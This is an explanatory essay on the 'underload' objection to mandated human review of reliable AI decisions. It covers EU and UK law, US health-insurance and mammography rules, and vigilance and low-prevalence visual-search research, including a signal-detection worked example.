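# Underload as an objection to mandated human review of highly reliable AI decisions

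## What does the objection say?

Several legal systems require a person to review an AI system's decisions, or at least to be able to overrule them. The underload objection is that we should not rely on this requirement when the system is highly reliable, because a reviewer who almost never has an error to find lets her attention lapse, and the review becomes a formality. The idea comes from research on pilots and control-room operators, and writers on AI regulation have since taken it up.

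Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims, and 50 of the decisions (0.5%) wrongly underpay, overpay or refuse a claimant. A reviewer who reads 200 decisions a day needs 50 working days to read them all and encounters, on average, one wrong decision a day. If the errors fall at random, she encounters none on a little over a third of her days, without being told which days those are.

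In human review, a person examines an individual AI decision and can change it, before or after it takes effect. Human oversight is a broader legal term that covers anyone who can monitor, interpret, override and stop an AI system, whether or not they look at every decision. For example, a manager who watches the weekly refusal rate and can switch the system off exercises oversight without reviewing any claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, a reviewer who misses every error provides no oversight.

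Underload means that a task demands so little that the person's attention or effort falls below what detecting an error needs. The term is used in transport engineering, where PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association, warns designers against automating so much that the user becomes bored or under-loaded. Underload is easily confused with automation bias, which means following an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes an example of automation bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them, their accuracy dropped significantly where the suggestion was wrong, and this happened without months of uneventful work.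 Underload also differs from complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A person can be complacent while very busy, whereas an underloaded reviewer may be trying hard and still find that her mind has wandered.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the objection has four premises and two conclusions.

1. The law demands that a human reviewer examine the system's decisions.
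2. The system is highly reliable, so wrong decisions are rare.
3. Reviewing a stream in which errors are rare asks little of the reviewer.
4. People of whom a task asks little detect few of the errors in it.
5. So the review is nominal: it takes place on paper but lets most wrong decisions through.
6. So the mandate buys little protection, and some false assurance besides.

Laws differ in whether they require a human reviewer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 policy documents by what they require. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasize the discretion of the official who uses the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that a person be able to override a high-risk system, which is less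 than requiring that a person be present. Under such a rule, the objection applies only if the office chooses to comply by having someone review every claim.

Reliability needs measuring in the office itself. The direct way is to have people decide a random sample of the AI's claims afresh, without seeing its answers. A vendor's test score is weaker evidence, because the claims that reach the office may not resemble the test set. The meaning of "highly reliable" also varies. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, applies the phrase to systems that outperform experts. One of its examples is a lung-cancer detector with an accuracy of 80%, against roughly 60% for experienced radiologists. Someone reviewing 200 such diagnoses a day would encounter 40 errors. She might miss many of them, but not because errors were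 rare. The objection therefore requires errors to be rare in absolute terms, and many systems that outperform human experts do not meet that condition.

The premise that rare errors make for light work is less certain than it looks, and it is the one people most readily take for granted. A claim with three employers and a disputed tenancy takes effort to check whether or not the AI got it right. Time spent per file, logs of which documents reviewers open, and ratings or physiological measures of workload could test the premise. If reviewers are busy and tired when they miss errors, something other than underload is causing the misses. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports mixed findings. One review found that staying vigilant imposes a high workload, while other research links the low demands of passive monitoring to boredom.

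Whether low demand leads to missed errors has to be tested by experiment. Comparable reviewers would check the same kind of file, with only the share of wrong decisions varied, and researchers would measure what percentage of the errors they catch. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors both when one file in five is wrong and when one in 200 is, rarity does no harm and the objection fails at this step. A result like the mammogram one cannot settle the matter, because it compares right suggestions with wrong ones and doesn't show what happens when wrong ones become scarce.

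For this argument, review is nominal if more than half of the errors get past the reviewer, which in the benefits office means at least 26 of the 50. The office can establish this only by counting the errors she misses, not by measuring how often she overrules the AI. Green notes that the EU's data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, in their guidance, treat very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But in the benefits office a perfect reviewer would agree with the AI 99.5% of the time, and one who never opened a file would agree 100% of the time. To interpret even that half-point difference, the office must already know which decisions were wrong.

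Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by staying alert and overruling the system too often. The In-Mind article collects studies in which people working with a more accurate system did worse than the system would have done alone, and attributes this partly to the human wish to contribute. If this is the usual pattern, the objection is wrong about why review fails, but the case for the mandate is no stronger.

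The final conclusion combines a claim about protection with a claim about false assurance, and the two need different evidence. How much protection the mandate provides depends on how many wrong decisions would remain with the reviewer and how many would remain without her. Showing false assurance requires evidence that officials or vendors behave differently because she is there, by testing less, buying a weaker system, or answering complaints by pointing to her signature. Green argues that they do, and that oversight rules create a "false sense of security". One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let courts consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as judges kept their discretion. The court reasoned in just the way he fears, but the case does not show how often agencies do the same. A comparison of similar agencies with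 and without a mandate would be better evidence than any number of such cases.

### Bainbridge's two arguments about monitoring

The objection goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and much of that work is checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

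Bainbridge makes two arguments about monitoring, which later writers tend to treat as one. The first is about attention. Citing Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour towards a source of information on which very little happens. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it for them. But somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not watch a system closely once it has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

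Bainbridge's other argument is about competence, and she calls this irony the more serious. The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask him to check its work. Where the designer can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than any person and takes more dimensions into account, so the operator cannot follow its steps in real time. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners turned to a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, he has no sound basis for deciding which results to accept, and Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

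The phrase "impossible task" is now cited in support of both points. Green uses it for a mismatch between skills and responsibilities, which is close to what Bainbridge meant. The EDPS quotes the same passage to show that operators may not be in the right psychological or cognitive state to step in, but the monitor in that passage is fully alert and still cannot tell whether the computer's decisions are correct. The underload objection depends on the half-hour argument and does not need the impossible task.

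It is unclear how well the half-hour argument applies to a benefits office. A reviewer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has to respond to one about every two and a half minutes. She can often return to a doubtful claim the next morning, an option reactor operators don't have. In half an hour she reads twelve or thirteen files, and the chance that at least one contains an error is about 6%. Her work is therefore uneventful only if errors, rather than files, count as events. Bainbridge was writing about displays that barely change, and she doesn't say which kind of event keeps a person alert.

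People often proposed keeping operators alert by artificially raising the rate of signals. She thought it a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

### From control rooms to AI rules

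Green's survey is probably the best-known attempt to use this literature against oversight laws, but it supports the objection's conclusion better than its premises. Much of his evidence concerns people who follow bad advice or overrule good advice, and several of his systems are far from reliable. He cites the Detroit police chief's admission that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective checking its matches would find an error in nearly every one, so a shortage of errors can't explain what went wrong there.

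Other writers have applied the attention argument itself to human oversight of AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so "uneventful and dull" that a normal person cannot help drifting off, and they conclude that the oversight would then be ineffective. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues more generally that people who supervise highly reliable systems for a long time become distracted and less sensitive to abnormal signals, and that their oversight can become a mere formality once they give up independent judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the point about "on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person watches a running system and steps in when needed, and supports it with a 1997 article on automation by Parasuraman and Riley. This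 takes the finding far from its original setting. A fleet supervisor who watches screens is fairly similar to Bainbridge's operator, but a caseworker with a stack of files is less so.

### Expertise and authority

Along with underload, critics of human review often complain that reviewers know too little to judge the AI's decisions and lack the power to change them. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help separate these complaints from underload. They hold that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and what to do), self-control (she can direct her attention and carry out what she decides) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). A reviewer without authority lacks causal power, and one without expertise lacks epistemic access. Underload undermines self-control,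 and it can do so even in a reviewer who meets the other three conditions.

The EDPS gives examples of the other failures. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, staff processed many notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The lack of review resembles the benefits office above, but the Robodebt staff were under pressure to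 get through the work, which is nearly the opposite of having too little to do.

Underload needs a different remedy from a lack of expertise or authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 26 of the AI Act obliges the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with sufficient authority. An office that complies has largely answered the complaints about expertise and authority. But it has done nothing to help a reviewer stay alert after reading 140 correct decisions in a row, even if she knows benefit law thoroughly and can overrule any decision.

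A simple trial would help to tell the failures apart. The same reviewer would receive, without warning, a day's files in which half the decisions are wrong. If she lacks expertise, she will still miss the errors she cannot recognise. If she lacks authority, she will see the errors but approve the decisions anyway. If underload was the problem, she should correct a larger share of the errors once she notices how common they are. That share would rise just as much if she had been skimming on purpose because she had come to trust the system, so the trial cannot separate underload from complacency.

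Over the years, underload can also lead to a loss of skill. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they do not use, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* bases its case mainly on that point. It argues that as the AI gets better, its overseer gets less practice and becomes less able to spot a mistake. It recommends structured practice without the system, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. This would maintain the reviewer's knowledge of benefit law, but it would not give her any more errors to find when she went back to the AI's files.

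## What do the laws require a human to do?

The objection's first premise is that the law requires a human to review the system's decisions. This is true of some laws but mostly false of the EU AI Act, which is often cited in this debate. For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that someone be able to overrule the AI, but leaves open whether anyone reads each decision. Data protection law comes closer to requiring review, because a set of restrictions does not apply to organisations that give a person real influence over the decision. Only some narrower rules, on facial recognition, platform work, health insurance and mammograms, require a person in every case they cover.

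### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14(1) requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text).

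The word "effectively" is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it, but to check that overseers notice wrong benefit decisions, she would have to watch them handle decisions whose right answers she already knew. Even then she would have no pass mark, since Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

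Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore left with the errors the provider could not remove, much like the operator in Bainbridge's process plants. The better the provider meets the other requirements, the fewer errors she has to find.

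Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The paragraph doesn't specify how much human review a given system needs. A tool that sorts incoming claims by urgency might need only a weekly check, while one that stops payments might need a person to confirm each stop.

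The fourth paragraph comes closest to a job description. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
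- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

All five are things the overseer must be able to do. The power to override comes closest to requiring review, because it must cover all 10,000 of the benefits office's claims. But an office could give a supervisor that power over every claim and have her read only a sample, along with the weekly refusal rate. Most decisions would then take effect without human review, and the office could still argue that it met the fourth paragraph. It is an open question whether a regulator would consider such light oversight commensurate for benefit claims.

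The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, describes one model in which a person monitors an automated process and another in which people keep only high-level control, such as deciding whether to use the system at all. Both allow full automation of the process. The EDPS gives a more demanding definition for automated decisions in general. It requires at least one operator to be actively involved in monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and intervening where necessary. This is closer to the kind of review the underload objection is about, but it comes from a policy paper and doesn't bind the benefits office.

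Automation bias is the only human failing that Article 14 names, and its remedy is for overseers to be aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy for underload, because a reviewer's mind can still wander by the 140th file even if she knows that it tends to. The omission of underload may matter less than it seems, though, because a provider whose design reliably makes overseers inattentive would have trouble showing that people can oversee the system "effectively".

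### Two people for every facial match

The fifth paragraph does require human review of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. How much the second person catches that the first missed depends on how independently they work.

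Even here, the objection may not apply, because the reviewers see only the matches. Suppose a stadium scans 100,000 visitors, ten of whom are on a watchlist. The system recognises all ten and wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the others, which makes about ten false matches. It has been right about 99.99% of the faces, yet half of the 20 matches that reach the reviewers are wrong. They have plenty of errors to find. (If the system had failed to recognise someone on the list, the rule would not have helped, since nobody has to check the non-matches.)

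The rule also has an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the Act's strictest review requirement might not apply where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

### What the deployer must do, and from when

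The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but it may organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

This means the AI Act can indirectly require review of every decision. If the instructions for the benefits system require a caseworker to confirm each refusal, the office has to arrange it. A cautious provider might well write such an instruction, since it takes little effort and moves the work to the customer. The premise would then be true for that office because of the provider's choice, not because of a general rule in the Act.

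Other duties in Article 26 concern the system as a whole. The deployer must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 does not require the deployer to estimate how many errors get past its reviewer, though an office could do so by combining those logs with a sample of claims decided afresh.

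Under Article 26, police forces that use remote biometric identification on recorded material may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This safeguard applies even where the two-person rule does not, but it does not specify a number of reviewers or a procedure for checking.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, credit and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, which the law firm CMS also gives. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 14, so the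 Omnibus delayed the oversight requirement without changing its content.

### Guidelines and standards in draft

There is still no official guidance on what Article 14 requires. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover which systems count as high-risk. In the draft, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements that high-risk systems must meet. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation on the draft was extended to 23 July 2026, and the target for adopting the final version is the end of 2026.

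Under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox reads it, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use. A benefits office therefore cannot escape the AI Act by adding a reviewer, though doing so can change which rules apply under data protection law.

Technical standards may eventually provide the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, referred readers to draft standard prEN 18229-1, which was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. That reference is now out of date, because CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) titles Part 1 "Logging", and human oversight has its own draft, prEN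 18229-3.

DIN, the German standards institute, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Only some of these would have a person review individual decisions before they take effect. The list has headings for "Overload and conflict" and for testing for automation bias but none for underload, though a clause under another heading could still cover it. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They would then hold the comments for the next version.

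### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and goes further towards requiring a person in each decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone's benefit claim clearly has such an effect.

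Article 22 lets an organisation automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Broadly, then, an organisation can either involve a human in every decision and stay outside Article 22, or automate under an exception and, in many cases, provide human intervention on request.

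These options give the reviewer very different work. Suppose the benefits office automates all 10,000 claims under a national law that gives claimants a right to human review. If 300 claimants ask for a review, and 30 of them have received a wrong decision, one in ten of the files the reviewer reads contains an error, compared with one in 200 if she reads every claim. The rarity of errors is then much less of a problem. But she never sees the other 20 errors, and people who have been overpaid have little reason to ask for a review.

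Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, so an office can't avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

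This changes the force of the underload objection. If the objection is right and the reviewer's attention has lapsed so far that she approves everything unread, her office is making solely automated decisions and needs one of the exceptions, rather than complying with a pointless rule. The problem is enforcement, because her approvals look much like a careful colleague's from the outside.

The guidelines help less when the reviewer does open the files. She may have full authority, know benefit law and look at all the relevant data, yet still miss 45 of the 50 errors because she takes in little of what she reads. She would seem to meet the authorities' criteria, which cover the reviewer and her procedure but set no minimum for the errors she catches. Article 22, as the authorities interpret it, might well allow this nominal review.

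### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender took the final step but could not explain how the score was calculated, and the agency that could explain it denied having made any decision.

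The judgment makes it harder to treat a person at the end of the process as proof that a human decided. But the Court did not have to say how to tell a careful reviewer from a clerk who simply follows the system. When the system is reliable, both will agree with it almost every time. If regulators looked only at how often reviewers agree with the AI, they would penalise organisations for using accurate systems. Regulators would need evidence of what the reviewer did with the file, or of what she does when the AI is wrong.

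### Has Article 22 changed?

As of late October 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed. In a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has proposed rewording it to state when solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the new structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

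A later text from the Council of the European Union (2026), dated May, describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its explanatory recital appears to keep a looser reading of the contract exception, under which automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders and insurers that want to automate, but would do little for a benefits office, which does not usually decide claims under a contract.

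The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides adopt a final text, the original Article 22 applies.

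### The UK's version

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

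The new statutory test is roughly the one the EU authorities had set out in guidelines. The Act also makes it easier to do without a reviewer. Organisations can make many significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and give them access to human intervention. For much UK decision-making, then, the law requires a person to be available when someone objects, so the first premise fails.

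### Rules that put a person in every case

The premise holds best in some specialised fields. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get work through apps, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. A platform can still use an algorithm to find accounts it may want to close, but a human must decide whether to close them. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

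Two US states have similar rules for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

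These rules focus on decisions that hurt someone, which can raise the proportion of reviewed files that contain errors. If 1,500 of the benefits office's 10,000 decisions were refusals, and 30 of the 50 errors were among them, a person who checked only refusals would find an error in one file in 50. Errors would still be rare, but four times as common as in the full set.

Mammography comes closest to the situation the objection describes. Under US federal rules based on the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram, and the written report must name her. To stay qualified, she must generally have interpreted at least 960 mammography examinations over the previous two years. A clinic can run AI on the images, but the physician must still read every image, including the normal ones, however accurate the software becomes.

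| Law | Who must act | On every case? | What counts as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Provider, by design; people assigned to oversight | No | People can effectively monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent, trained people with authority | Every biometric match the deployer acts on, with exceptions for policing, migration, borders and asylum | Both verify and confirm the match separately |
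| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Only if the provider's instructions require it | Suitable staff with support; use according to instructions; monitoring |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Every significant decision, unless an exception applies | A person with authority and competence considers the relevant data and has actual influence |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Often only on request | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards that include human intervention |
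| EU Platform Work Directive | A human being at the platform | Every restriction, suspension or termination | The person takes the decision |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent professional | Every denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity | Considers the recommendation, history and individual circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Every denial based on medical necessity | Individual review with independent medical judgment |
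| US mammography rules | Qualified physician | Every mammogram | Interprets the images; the report names her |

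## Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays or tumours in mammograms, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and expertise seems to give little protection. They appear to miss more mainly because they want more evidence before they call something a target, whereas the underload objection describes a lapse of attention. It is less certain that people who check an AI system's decisions also miss more errors when errors are rare, because researchers have rarely varied how often the AI is wrong and then counted the errors people caught.

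### Watching for a rare signal

The oldest evidence comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators overlooked signals late in a watch. In his clock test of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour argument is based on it.

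Mackworth compared how well people detected signals at the start of a watch and later in it, and the signals were rare throughout. The vigilance decrement is therefore an effect of time, and it supports the objection only indirectly. If it carried over to the benefits office, the reviewer would catch more of the errors at nine in the morning than at eleven, but that might also happen if a fifth of the decisions were wrong.

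Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, applied the method to automation. In a flight simulation, one group had to do a tracking task, manage fuel and monitor the engines at the same time. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Participants had a single failure to notice in a 30-minute session. In the group with three jobs and the group with the simple task, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Even one failure in half an hour is more frequent than in the benefits office, where the reviewer encounters about one wrong decision a day.

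### Searching for a rare target

Visual search experiments test rarity more directly, because researchers can vary prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, without changing the pictures or the instructions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This rise in the share of targets missed is called the prevalence effect.

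When threats are rare, people who search X-rays of luggage look at fewer objects per image and are quicker to answer that there is no threat, according to the eye-tracking study *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a reviewer who opens the application form and the payslip but no longer opens the tenancy agreement.

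*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. But without a miss rate for the same screeners and the same threats at a higher prevalence, we can't tell whether they missed the threats because threats are rare or because these ones were hard to see.

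Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists missed cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist screening practice. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The practice missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

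This is probably the best evidence for the premise, since the readers were experts, the prevalence was realistic and each image needed a decision. But the setting changed along with the prevalence. In the special session the radiologists knew they were in a study and didn't have a clinic to run, which may explain some of the gap between 12% and 30%.

Checking identity documents is a little more like checking an AI's decision, because the checker judges whether two things agree. In *You shall not pass*, participants decided whether a photo ID matched a face. Whether mismatches or matches made up only 20% of the pairs, participants made more errors on the rarer kind. So rarity made people worse at detecting fake IDs, even when one in five was fake.

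### Two ways to miss an error

A reviewer can miss an error because it looked no different from a correct decision, or because it looked odd but not odd enough for her to object. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these two causes separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets (here, errors) from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says "target".

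Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study human oversight. The target is an error by the AI. A hit is an error that the overseer reports, and a false alarm is a correct output that she reports as an error. Langer et al. count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who thinks fairness means treating like claims alike will disagree about which decisions are errors with one who wants equal refusal rates across ethnic groups. An unequal refusal rate also shows up only across many decisions, so a reviewer could read every file carefully and still not see it.

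To see how rarity affects the criterion, suppose the reviewer gives each decision in the benefits office a score for how suspicious it looks. Correct decisions average 0 and wrong ones average 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The distance between the two averages, here 2, is her sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose also that failing to catch a wrong decision is exactly as bad as objecting to a right one. She then does best to object only when the decision is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, the best criterion is

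d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

When half the decisions are wrong, the second term is zero, so the best criterion is 1, halfway between the averages. She catches 84% of the errors and objects to 16% of the correct decisions.

When 0.5% of decisions are wrong, then before she opens a file the odds are 199 to 1 that the decision is correct, and the evidence in the file has to outweigh those odds. The natural logarithm of 199 is about 5.29, so the best criterion is 1 + 5.29/2, or about 3.65. Most wrong decisions don't look that suspicious. She catches about 5% of them, or two or three of the 50, and objects to about one of the 9,950 correct ones.

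This reviewer misses almost every error, but given how well she can tell right decisions from wrong ones, her judgments are most accurate overall when she does. If she had kept her criterion at 1, she would have caught 42 errors but objected to nearly 1,600 correct decisions.

The choice is much easier for a reviewer who is better at telling errors from correct decisions. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer catches at three levels of sensitivity, using the best criterion for each level.

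| Sensitivity (d′) | Errors caught when half the decisions are wrong | Errors caught when 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 5% |
| 3 | 93% | 40% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |

The three reviewers differ by 14 percentage points when errors are common and by 70 when errors are rare. An office that judges its reviewers only on a training set full of errors could easily think they are all good enough.

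The result also depends on the stakes. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as objecting to a correct decision, the best criterion for the reviewer with a d′ of 2 drops from 3.65 to about 2.15. She then catches 44% of the errors but also makes about 157 needless objections. A 20-to-1 ratio may well be reasonable where an objection only sends the file to a colleague for ten minutes and a missed error leaves someone without rent money.

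When targets become rare, people generally shift their criterion in the right direction, but by less than the formula requires for maximum accuracy. The reviewer also has to act on her own estimate of the error rate, which may be far from 0.5%. The In-Mind article reports that people tend to treat automated aids as less reliable than they are, even after seeing accuracy figures. A reviewer who does this will set a looser criterion, catch more errors and overrule more correct decisions.

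### What rarity changes

The most thorough test of whether rarity affects sensitivity or the criterion is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%).

At low prevalence, the searchers' criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with no difference. The criterion shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

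The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%, so there is little evidence at rates as low as the benefits office's 0.5%.

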